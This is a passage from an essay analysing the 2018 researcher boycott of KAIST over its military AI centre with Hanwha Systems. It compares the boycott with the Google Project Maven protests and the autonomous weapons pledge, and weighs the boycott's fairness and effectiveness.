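# The 2018 KAIST boycott as a precedent for AI researchers' activism against military AI

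## What happened at KAIST in 2018, and what did the boycott obtain?

In April 2018, more than fifty researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics boycotted KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, over a military research centre it had opened with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They announced on 4 April that they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or work with it until it met their demand. They ended the boycott on 9 April, after the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". AI researchers had signed open letters against autonomous weapons before, but as Hsu observed in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, this time they singled out one university and made their future collaboration with it conditional.

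### The weapons and the UN talks

A lethal autonomous weapon uses software to select and attack human targets without a person making the final decision. Beck, Beenes and Kayser point out in *Conflicted intelligence* (2020), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, that militaries could add this ability to a drone, a tank, a fighter jet or a ship.

Opponents of these weapons want to keep the standard of "meaningful human control", which means that a person must have real control over each use of force. There has never been agreement on precisely what that requires. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, applied the phrase to identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and to individual attacks. Under that interpretation, an operator who launches a weapon and leaves it to find its own targets does not have control. It is much less clear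 how closely an operator must watch, or how much they must know about the target.

In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, released it with the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, at a conference in Buenos Aires. *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018), the Korea Times article that set off the boycott, summarised the signatories' argument that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear arms, require neither a great deal of money nor rare raw materials. They concluded that every significant military power could mass-produce these weapons, and that some would reach terrorists and dictators through the black market.

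States were discussing the same weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members had met on the subject since 2014 and held formal talks since November 2017. The next session was due to open in Geneva on 9 April 2018. By that month, 22 states had called for a pre-emptive ban, but the CCW works by consensus, so a minority of states could block one. South Korea took part in these talks, and in 2015 its delegates had said they were "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control".

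### From the opening to the boycott

KAIST and Hanwha Systems opened their Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2018. New Atlas' *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons* quoted the four research tasks from KAIST's announcement: command and decision systems, navigation algorithms for very large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training systems, and object tracking and recognition. Later that month a Hanwha official gave Jun much the same list and said the partners hoped to finish by the end of the year. Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part alongside Hanwha staff. Jun wrote that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms", a phrase the boycott letter later repeated.

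Walsh wrote to KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, to ask what the centre was doing. On 5 March, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to South Korea's foreign minister and sent Shin a copy. It asked the minister to clarify reports that the centre would develop fully autonomous weapons, and to take up the matter at the April session of the CCW. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who signed the boycott, told Hsu that Walsh and the Campaign had both written to Shin and that, as far as he knew, neither had received a reply. Since the Campaign had only copied Shin on its letter, it was mainly Walsh whom KAIST failed to answer. Walsh waited two weeks, then proposed a boycott and began collecting signatures. Russell also wrote privately to a former KAIST president, Steve Kang, who apparently knew nothing of the contract because KAIST had concluded it after he left office.

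In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) said they would boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin gave assurances that "the Center will not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". For example, they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to any project in which it took part. One roboticist thought a boycott this broad was "a bit extreme" (Crowder, 2018). The condition for ending it was narrow, because the signatories did not ask KAIST to close the centre, cancel the contract or let anyone inspect the work. They also urged KAIST to turn to uses of AI that improve lives, but did not make that a condition.

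The organisers reported 56 signatories from 30 countries, but *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces a list of 57 names, and the 30 countries include Hong Kong and Taiwan. The signatories were professors, and 37 of them worked in Europe. Among the best known were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, who both worked in Canada. Only four worked in the United States, the country with the largest military research budget, and none worked in South Korea. The pressure on KAIST therefore came from abroad, from people who could deny it international contacts but had no inside view of the centre.

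The researchers were partly worried about KAIST's partner, Hanwha Systems. Norway had excluded Hanwha from its national pension fund on ethical grounds because the group helped make cluster munitions. An international convention bans these weapons, but South Korea has not joined it. In Park's *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, however, a Hanwha Systems spokesman said that the parent company, Hanwha Corporation, made the munitions. The researchers also attributed the SGR-A1 sentry gun, which they called a "fully autonomous weapon", to Hanwha Systems. But New Atlas cited reports that South Korea's sentry robots on the northern border cannot fire without human approval.

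### Five days in April

Walsh timed the announcement for the week before the CCW session and said he hoped it would "add urgency" there. KAIST answered within hours. Its denial had begun when a journalist asked for comment before the letter's planned release on 4 April, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

Shin said the boycott had saddened him. He denied that KAIST had "any intention to engage in development of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and promised that the university would not conduct research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He said the centre's purpose was to develop algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, with KAIST educating researchers and giving advice. KAIST told The Korea Herald (*Korea’s KAIST rebuts global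 boycott*) that it had emailed its position to the signatories and that some had thanked it for clearing the matter up. The Korean side therefore saw its response as correcting a false allegation, and Shin said he was reaffirming an existing position.

Walsh did not call off the boycott immediately. He told the Taipei Times that KAIST had made "two significant concessions", one on autonomous weapons and one on human control, but that he had to consult the other signatories. He also questioned how anyone could keep meaningful control of an unmanned submarine that was underwater and out of contact. He told Times Higher Education (*Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, 2018) that KAIST had left "some questions unanswered", and that he "had been advised" of four autonomous weapons projects at the centre, including a submarine. The article does not name his source. KAIST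 had announced four tasks, one of them for undersea vehicles, so Walsh was probably describing those tasks in harsher terms.

On 9 April, the day the CCW talks resumed, the researchers rescinded the boycott and said they would again visit and host KAIST researchers and collaborate with them. In the release that Conn reprinted, they based the decision on Shin's denial and his promise, both of which Times Higher Education had already printed on 4 April. The next five days gave Walsh time to consult his colleagues but brought no further public concession, and the release contains no answer to his question about the submarine.

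### The demand and the result

The boycott obtained everything the letter asked for. The signatories had asked KAIST's president, Shin, for an assurance about the centre, and he gave one in nearly their own words that covered all research at KAIST.

Shin had given only an assurance. On 5 April, the day after the boycott began, KAIST told Park that it would continue its defence research and its cooperation with Hanwha Systems. The month before, it had signed an agreement with the South Korean army on combat development. The centre stayed open under the same contract. KAIST and the boycotters did not agree on any inspections, reporting or test for whether a project had enough human control. Hanwha Systems, which would be free to use the centre's algorithms, was not a party to the promise. South Korea's diplomats had voiced the same concern about human control three years earlier, so Shin committed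 his university to little that his government had not already endorsed in principle.

Russell told Hsu that the declaration was "the best we could hope for" short of KAIST repudiating the contract, and that many signatories thought they would have to watch the university's work to see whether the declaration meant anything. Sohn, in *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST*, reported a broader assurance that KAIST would not develop "AI-based weapons" at all, although Shin had ruled out only those that lack meaningful human control.

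### Misreported, abandoned or renamed?

Whether KAIST's research changed depends on what it was planning in February. The press may have misdescribed the work, in which case there was no weapons project to give up. KAIST may instead have planned to develop a weapon and then dropped the plan, or it may have continued the same work and described it in milder terms.

Some of the reporting was wrong. Jun had listed the centre's four tasks and, separately, given examples of what AI arms in general might include: a missile that adjusts its own speed and altitude, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Reporters abroad confused the two. Fortune (2018) reported that the project aimed to create software for such missiles, submarines and quadcopters by the end of 2018, applying the Hanwha official's deadline to Jun's general examples. The boycotters made the same mistake in their release of 9 April,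 writing that KAIST was reportedly developing weapons "which would search for and eliminate targets without human control". Jun had used those words to define AI arms in general, not to describe anything at KAIST.

Misreporting is only part of the explanation. According to Park, the partners had announced in a press release that they were joining the competition in autonomous arms, and the chief executive of Hanwha Systems had spoken of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". An autonomous weapon would need object tracking and probably a command system. KAIST could also have corrected the story in March, when Walsh first asked.

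The idea that KAIST dropped a plan has the least evidence, although it is reflected in Hsu's headline. KAIST did not announce that it had cancelled any task, and nobody produced a design or a contract clause for a weapon that would choose its own targets. At least one line of work seems to have continued. *Geophysical Navigation for UUV without External Telemetry Systems* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2020), a Hanwha-funded paper by KAIST and Hanwha Systems researchers, addresses navigation for unmanned submarines, though it does not mention the centre.

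There is firmer evidence that KAIST changed how it described the work. In February it had listed command systems and object tracking among the four tasks. Shin's statement in April omitted both and added logistics. KAIST also removed the notice of the opening from its website and, as Park noticed, began calling Hanwha Systems an "IT firm". The change was not thorough, since the Taipei Times still attributed all four original tasks to the university that week.

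The most likely account combines the first and last possibilities: newspapers and boycotters overstated the centre's purpose, and KAIST responded by changing its description of the research and adding a promise, while the research continued. KAIST was not necessarily acting in bad faith, since a university that had never meant to build autonomous weapons might well have done the same. But the tasks Shin left out are the ones closest to choosing targets, and the boycott gave no outsider the access needed to settle the matter.

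### The ethics subcommittee and the code

KAIST took up the ethics of AI more formally after the boycott. In June 2018 it set up an ethics subcommittee under its AI institute (Jun, 2018, *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*). On 21 June the institute held a public forum on AI ethics and policy. The British research project UnBias (2018) listed Walsh among the invited speakers, ten weeks after he had lifted his own ban on visiting. He was due to speak about the ethical case for and against autonomous weapons and the state of the UN talks.

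The AI institute at KAIST also displays a "Codes of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence" on its website, as an undated image. *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list*, a 2020 news article, mentions that KAIST had developed its own standard. The subcommittee was certainly created in June 2018, but Jun reported it without mentioning a code, a rule on weapons research or a power to review contracts such as the one with Hanwha Systems. It is unclear whether the code restricts weapons research, and the explicit commitment on that point remains the one in Shin's April statement.

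## How did the boycott differ from the Google protests and the weapons pledge of 2018?

On 4 April 2018, the day Walsh announced the KAIST boycott, the New York Times published a letter in which Google employees asked the company to leave a Pentagon AI programme. In July more than two thousand people pledged not to help make lethal autonomous weapons. The three actions involved some of the same people but had different targets and results.

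### Google and Project Maven

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Maven used machine learning to find and label vehicles and other objects in the footage, in up to 38 categories, and let the military track individuals as they came and went. Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, cited reports that the military had used it against the Islamic State since December 2017. Maven analysed images for human analysts and was not itself an autonomous weapon.

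Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017, but many employees learned of it only in late February 2018, when information about the project appeared on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron made it public in early March. Google told them that it was supplying open-source software for recognising objects in unclassified images, and that the software "flags images for human review" and was for "non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons.

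The employees objected in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Greene had excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that the military could easily use the technology for those tasks once it was delivered. They asked Pichai to cancel the project immediately and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full letter.

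Accounts of the protest give different numbers of signatures, mainly because the number kept growing. The Washington Times (2018) reported more than 3,100 as of 4 April. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 by mid-May, when about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported more than 4,000 at the start of June.

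Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some who left believed that people, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work. Others were unhappy that executives had become less open with staff, or that Google had sponsored a conservative political conference. They spoke to Gizmodo anonymously, but Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, has since discussed the protest under her own name with a reporter who shares her surname (Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

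Academics joined the protest in May, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental organisation co-founded by researchers worried about autonomous weapons, started an open letter supporting the employees. It had nearly 300 signatures by 15 May, according to The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018), and 1,179 by 25 June. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* disputed that Google was only providing free software, since it was also supplying engineers' expertise. The letter argued that commanders who came to trust the object recognition would be tempted to reduce human review or drop it, and that the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board armed drones. This prediction about where Maven might lead connected Google's contract to the weapons that worried the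 KAIST boycotters.

### What Google gave up

On 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Google therefore kept working on the project for about nine more months, although the employees had asked it to cancel immediately.

There is good evidence that the protest caused this decision. According to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018), Greene told an internal meeting that the backlash was the reason. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to prevent a rebellion. Both accounts rely on leaks from that meeting, but they agree. The evidence about KAIST is weaker, because Shin maintained that he was only restating an existing position.

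Google published its first AI principles the same month. Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

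Google also said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. Its pledge to rule out weapons was narrower than the employees' request that it rule out all warfare technology.

These principles, which Google kept in this form until 2025, might not even have excluded Maven. Google could have argued that labelling vehicles for a human analyst does not "directly" facilitate injury, and it did not specify which surveillance norms it meant. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), noted that Google itself acknowledged that others, including the military, might repurpose its AI, and asked what responsibility a developer still has after releasing its products. The principles gave outsiders no say in such questions, so Google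 interpreted its own rules.

Greene's division was also still pursuing JEDI, a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) recounts that Google dropped out of the bidding in October.

### The pledge of July 2018

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge on 18 July in Stockholm, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main annual meetings. By then over 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed it, according to Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), which names Walsh as another key organiser.

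In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, the signatories hold that people should never leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. They argue on moral grounds that machines should not make such decisions when other people, or nobody, will be culpable. They also argue that the weapons would be destabilising because a single group could start an arms race that the world lacks the means to manage. They call on governments to create laws and norms against the weapons. Since there are none yet, they promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

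Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, and its three founders signed as individuals. Google did not sign, although its head of research, Jeff Dean, and more than a dozen of its engineers did. KAIST and Hanwha Systems are not on the list of organisations either. Many of the organisations that did sign are learned societies, research institutes and small software firms, and most of them probably gave up very little by signing.

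Conn explains that the pledge does not cover today's drones, which people control, or autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could have worked on Maven without breaking the pledge, and probably also on a weapon whose operator approves each strike after a glance at a screen. Shin's promise was stricter on this point, because it required human control to be "meaningful". The pledge also does not define "support", so it is unclear whether publishing research that an arms company later uses would count.

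The pledge has no means of enforcement, such as monitoring, reporting or penalties, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a signatory has broken it. Anyone can sign through a form on the website.

The pledge was still a new step for many of the people who signed it. Earlier letters had asked the UN to act, but this was the first time those involved had individually promised not to develop the weapons, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). Conn overstated this by writing that AI leaders had now "for the first time, taken concrete action". Three months earlier, some of the same people had put pressure on KAIST by boycotting it.

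### The three actions compared

| | KAIST boycott | Google protests | Weapons pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acted** | More than 50 professors outside South Korea | Over 4,000 Google employees by June, with academics supporting them | 2,400 individuals and over 160 organisations at launch |
| **On whom** | A university where none of them worked | Their own employer | Themselves, with an appeal to governments |
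| **What they could withhold** | Visits, invitations and joint research | Their work and their goodwill | Their own future work on these weapons |
| **What they demanded** | An assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control | Immediate cancellation of Maven and a ban on building warfare technology | Laws and norms against lethal autonomous weapons, and more signatories |
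| **What they got** | The assurance, extended to all research at KAIST | No renewal after March 2019, and principles against AI for weapons | Signatures and publicity, but no law |
| **Who could check it** | No outsider | Google staff, in part | Nobody had the task or the powers |

The boycotters could put pressure on KAIST because it needed contact with researchers abroad. According to the letter from Walsh and colleagues, KAIST had 60 professors working in AI, and the boycott would have affected all of them, whether or not they had anything to do with the centre. Shin therefore had to consider the whole university's standing. The signatories risked little, since each gave up contact with only one institution. But this kind of boycott works only on an organisation that wants foreign academics to visit and work with it. It would have put much less pressure on an arms manufacturer, and the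 boycotters did not try it on Hanwha Systems.

Google's employees had far more to lose, because they were challenging the company that paid them. They also knew more, because they had found out about the contract from inside. They could protest in meetings and in the press, and they could resign. Only about a dozen of the roughly 4,000 signatories are known to have done so, a loss Google could easily have absorbed. The resignations mattered more as a warning that others might follow and that new recruits might stay away. The warning was credible because AI specialists were scarce, and Belfield attributes the success of such activism in large part to that scarcity. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, likewise stresses that AI researchers and engineers may have more specialised skills and more mobility than the gig and contract workers whom scholars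 of collective action usually study.

Google's employees could withhold only what Google contributed to Project Maven. Google had said that its software was open source, so the military could keep using it after the company left but would lose the help of Google's engineers.

The pledge's signatories had nobody to bargain with and bound themselves instead. The pledge would affect a weapons developer only if enough talented people refused to work on such weapons, or if making them became shameful. Tegmark was hoping for the second effect when he spoke of the need to "stigmatize and prevent" the abuse of AI. A public promise may also restrain a well-known signatory, since colleagues can remind them of it, but only if somebody notices a breach.

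The demands also differed in breadth. Google could have agreed at once to what the boycotters asked of KAIST and still kept its contract, because people reviewed Maven's output. The employees asked Google never to build warfare technology, and Shin would probably have had to close the centre to meet that demand. This difference helps explain why the boycotters got everything they asked for in days, while the employees got only part of what they wanted after about three months. But the employees' partial success included the end of a contract, while KAIST kept its contract with Hanwha Systems.

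It is easier to check whether a contract has ended than whether a promise about human control has been kept, though only slightly in this case. The Defense Department would not tell Conger and Cameron which companies worked on Maven, so outsiders would have had to rely on Google, its staff or the press to learn whether the company had left.

### Did one action lead to another?

The three campaigns shared signatories. At least 30 of the 57 people named on the KAIST letter also signed the pledge, including Walsh, Russell and Bengio. Walsh and Bengio signed the academics' letter to Google as well. Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who helped write that letter, had already signed the KAIST letter and later signed the pledge. All of this happened in under five months, from the opening of the KAIST centre on 20 February to the launch of the pledge on 18 July.

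The boycott cannot have started the Google protests, because employees were already objecting to Maven in February and the story was in the press a month before the boycott became public. Maven could in principle have encouraged the boycott, since Walsh was collecting signatures in March, but there is no evidence that it did. The KAIST letter does not mention Google, and Russell told Hsu that Walsh acted after being alerted to the Korea Times article. The employees did not mention KAIST either. Tom's Hardware's *Don't Be Evil* reported that the two campaigns were happening "at the same time" without suggesting that one had caused the other.

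The evidence that the Google campaign influenced the pledge is stronger. In May, the academics asked Google to promise that it would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade or use" of such weapons. The pledge contains almost the same phrase, and the Future of Life Institute had quoted the academics' demand on its website (Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*). The organisers of the pledge probably took the phrase from the academics' letter, although both could have used an older text.

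There is no comparable evidence that the KAIST boycott led to the pledge. Meyer (2018), in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*, mentioned the boycott when the pledge came out, but did not claim that it had inspired the pledge. The known link is Walsh, who organised the boycott, helped to organise the pledge, and had been campaigning against these weapons since at least 2015.

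## Was the boycott judged a fair and effective way to set a norm?

Walsh wanted the boycott to have an effect beyond KAIST. According to Conn, he said it sent "a clear message that the AI & Robotics community do not support" autonomous weapons. He was trying to strengthen a norm, a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave, which groups uphold more by approval and blame than by law. Some commentators doubted that KAIST deserved so much of the blame, and others asked whether blaming one university would change what the rest did.

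### A whole university for one laboratory

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called it "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over the work of one laboratory. His view is supported by the fact that only 25 KAIST researchers were to work at the centre. Most of the others affected by the boycott probably had no say in the contract with Hanwha Systems. The objection is that collective punishment penalises people for a decision that others made.

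In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Crowder (2018) granted that Arkin might have a point. But he expected the UN talks that week to achieve little, and replied that "perhaps only extreme actions have a chance" of slowing the development of these weapons. His argument is about effectiveness and does not make the boycott any fairer to a KAIST researcher who has nothing to do with weapons. It does help explain why the boycott was so broad. The centre was only six weeks old and probably had few foreign partners, so boycotting it alone would have put little pressure on anyone.

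A better defence is that the signatories made the boycott easy to end. Shin could end it for everybody with one statement, and it lasted only five days. Arkin's objection would have been much stronger if Shin had refused, because the letter set no end date and the bystanders could not have met the demand themselves.

### Had the field already agreed?

Russell told Hsu that he normally has "misgivings" about boycotts but considered this one "appropriate" because AI researchers had already taken a public stand against lethal autonomous weapons, with broad agreement. He compared their responsibility to that of doctors, who "have a strict policy against participating in executions", and rejected the idea that scientists should leave political matters to politicians. On this view, the boycotters were asking colleagues to follow their profession's rules. But medical associations adopt such rules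 formally, while AI researchers had only open letters. According to Belfield, about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the 2015 letter by 2020, but the signatures do not show how many colleagues disagreed.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that provides a better test of Russell's claim. In September and October 2019, the team contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. If their own organisation decided to work on them, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Only 17% of those contacted took part, and people with strong views on ethics may have been more likely to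 reply. The survey also took place a year and a half after the boycott, which may have influenced opinion. Even so, the results support Russell's belief that the field broadly opposed these weapons.

The survey does not support a boycott over military research in general. Only 6% of respondents strongly opposed work on logistics algorithms for the military, and Shin had described the centre's work as partly logistics. The norm therefore applied to KAIST only if the centre was developing autonomous weapons, and the boycotters had relied on press reports about this that were partly wrong.

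The respondents also trusted the military less than the public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, those who worked in the United States gave the US military an average trust rating of 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. Other citizens may therefore see a norm shared by AI researchers as the politics of one profession. *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opposed the Google protesters' position three weeks after Google said it would leave Project Maven. Walsh was closer to the commentary's view than the boycott might suggest. He objected to letting a machine decide who lives and who dies, but he told Times Higher Education that AI had legitimate military uses and that clearing a minefield was "a perfect job for a robot".

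### Why KAIST and not others?

KAIST was far from the only university doing military research on AI. In their 2020 study for the peace organisation PAX, Beck and colleagues described several others:

- **Carnegie Mellon University** in Pittsburgh spent $172 million of direct Pentagon funding in the year to June 2017, and worked on a programme to develop offensive tactics for swarms. In February 2019 the US Army launched an AI task force based at the university, and one of its projects had links to Project Maven.
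- **Tsinghua University** in Beijing set up a laboratory for technologies with both civilian and military uses, especially AI. It received 100 million yuan (about €13 million) for research on cooperation between humans and machines, including in combat.
- **The University of New South Wales in Canberra**, a campus of Walsh's own university, joined the University of Queensland in February 2019 in a study of how to make autonomous weapons behave ethically. The Australian Defence Department paid A$9 million for the five-year project, whose lead researcher hoped to convince people that such weapons are "a force for good".

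PAX also listed the University of Cambridge, where one of the boycotters worked, among the British universities that cooperate with the defence ministry or arms companies.

Some of this work cannot count against the boycotters, because the Canberra project and the Army's task force began ten months after the April 2018 boycott. The boycotters also had good reasons to start with KAIST, which had drawn attention to itself by opening the centre with an arms company that spoke of weapons and by not answering Walsh's letter.

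They do not explain why the boycotters targeted only KAIST. Carnegie Mellon's military funding was older than the boycott, and when Walsh announced the action, he named the United States, China, Russia and the UK, but not South Korea, as countries where prototypes of autonomous weapons were under development. PAX reports that AI experts criticised the idea behind the Canberra project and that Carnegie Mellon's student newspaper ran an article protesting against the Army's presence, but it mentions no boycott of either university. One likely reason is that Carnegie Mellon is a leading centre of AI research, and many of the signatories would have found it much harder to cut ties with it than with KAIST.

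This selectivity weakened the norm, because other institutions have less reason to treat a rule as binding if researchers enforce it only against an institution they can do without. But the selectivity did not make the demand on KAIST unreasonable, since Shin could agree to it whatever other universities did.

The Korean and Japanese press raised different concerns. Park, in the Korea Times, was harder on KAIST than on the foreign boycotters, and the line above the article read that KAIST "vows to develop 'AI weapons'" despite the controversy. In an editorial that April, The Japan Times called the affair an example of a dilemma that more and more researchers face as civilian and military work become harder to separate. It reported Shin's assurances but noted that KAIST would keep working with Hanwha's defence business.

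Japanese universities were also debating military funding. According to PAX, the defence ministry began offering universities research subsidies in 2015, and these grew from 300 million yen that year to 11 billion in 2017. In March 2018, the month before the boycott, Kyoto University adopted a policy against all military research. A university that sets such a rule for itself avoids the charge of selective targeting, because the rule covers all its projects equally. But Kyoto's rule is much broader than what the boycotters asked of KAIST, and would presumably exclude Walsh's mine-clearing robot.

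### Did other universities take notice?

Russell thought the assurance was the most the boycotters could expect, and that it needed watching. Bengio was satisfied "for now", in Hsu's words, and was more hopeful about boycotts in general. "Even if it does not work all the time, it's worth doing it," he said, because the most important side effect is to educate people, governments and organisations about the moral aspects of AI.

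Bengio's argument is hard to refute, since almost any publicity could count as education. The lesson was also partly false, because the press reports contained errors. Hsu's prediction that many universities would think twice before starting similar projects is easier to check. The Canberra and Carnegie Mellon projects are evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Both included work on ethics, so universities may have become more careful about how they presented military AI, but PAX does not connect that work with KAIST.

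PAX was convinced that the boycott had worked. Beck and colleagues opened their study with KAIST and returned to it in their chapter on what universities can do. They concluded that universities play an important part in developing technologies that could be used in lethal autonomous weapons, and that scientists can help to prevent this. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, since nobody has shown that KAIST had a weapons project that the boycott could have stopped.

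The study also reprints the four rules of KAIST's code of ethics for AI. One is that AI "in any events should not injure people". Another requires an AI system to have people confirm its final decision when its confidence is low or the risk is high. Read literally, the rule against injury would exclude every weapon. But the code describes how AI systems should behave, and does not mention weapons, contracts or any review of research, so probably no one at KAIST could use it to stop a project.

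PAX's own proposals are more practical. It recommended that universities:

- publicly commit themselves not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons
- have an ethics committee assess each new project
- assess the possible uses of all the technology they develop
- add a clause to their contracts, especially with defence ministries and arms producers, to keep the technology out of such weapons
- make sure that staff know what their work is for and can discuss their concerns openly

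Shin's promise met the first of these recommendations. The boycotters did not ask for the contract clause, which would have added most to what they obtained because it would have bound Hanwha Systems as well as KAIST. PAX did not oppose all cooperation with the military, and the KAIST centre's tasks would fall into different categories under its distinctions. It counted navigation among the less controversial uses, but listed software for detecting objects and tracking targets among the technologies that call for concern.

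Rules for universities were still being proposed in 2024. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), a position paper for a machine-learning conference, mentions the KAIST letter among researchers' earlier protests and calls for clear institutional rules on which military projects are acceptable. Like PAX, it does not ask universities to give up military funding altogether. Such rules answer the objections about fairness better than a boycott does, since they apply to every project and do not penalise bystanders, but they depend on a university's willingness to adopt them.

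### Persuasion and bargaining

Why did KAIST respond so quickly? Belfield offers two explanations for the successes of AI activism: experts can persuade, and skilled workers can bargain.

The first explanation treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, which is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a policy aim. The scientists and strategists who helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 are a well-known example. Belfield takes from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions under which such a community is more likely to persuade:

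1. The issue is uncertain, and people consider it important.
2. The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.
3. The subject suits expert argument, because it involves technical systems and respected data, and the experts' goals are compatible with the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts act early, or while officials still treat the matter as a technical one.
5. They are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals.

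Belfield judged that all five factors broadly favoured AI researchers in 2020. One reservation was that nobody had data on the humanitarian harm of weapons that armies had yet to deploy. Another was that supporters of cooperation with the military might become more united than its opponents.

Persuasion explains little of what happened at KAIST, though. Shin did not answer Walsh's private letter and responded only when the boycott was about to become public. By then the researchers were relying on bargaining power. Belfield, following the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, uses this term to mean how much one side can make the other lose by holding out, and how well it can bear or escape its own losses.

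Dau-Schmidt and Ellis list five conditions that affect whether workers win. Belfield found that four of them favoured AI specialists at technology companies. The boycotters were not KAIST's employees, so the same conditions give a different result for them:

| Condition | Employees of technology companies, according to Belfield | The boycotters of KAIST |
|---|---|---|
| **What the organisation provides** | Favourable: services need constant upkeep, and consumer companies fear bad publicity | Favourable: a research university needs a good name and foreign contacts |
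| **How the two sides bargain** | Unfavourable: few workers have unions, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements | Mixed: KAIST could not dismiss or silence them, but they could not see its plans |
| **Whether the work can go on without them** | Favourable: companies depend on highly skilled staff | Unfavourable: KAIST and Hanwha staffed the centre themselves |
| **Whether others could replace them** | Favourable: demand for AI specialists exceeds supply | Mixed: few researchers are as eminent as Hinton or Bengio, but thousands of others had not joined |
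| **Commitment to acting together** | Favourable: several employees have resigned in public | Favourable but untested: the boycott cost each signatory little and ended in days |

The boycotters could therefore embarrass and isolate KAIST, but they could not stop the centre's work. That was enough because they asked for so little. If Shin refused, his researchers stood to lose contacts abroad, and the university would have had to live with the label of a maker of "killer robots". If he agreed, he only had to publish a statement that matched his government's stated position, and he could keep the contract. With so little to give up, one would expect a quick reply, and the Taipei Times (2018) reported that it came "within hours". Belfield writes that KAIST "soon clarified" that it would not work on these weapons, which was easier than changing its position.

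The quick success is therefore weak evidence of the boycotters' power. KAIST gave them a promise that required little of it, and they might not have won a larger concession, such as the end of the contract or a right to inspect the work. KAIST announced during the boycott that it would continue its defence research, which suggests that it would have resisted both.

### Was an assurance the right thing to ask for?

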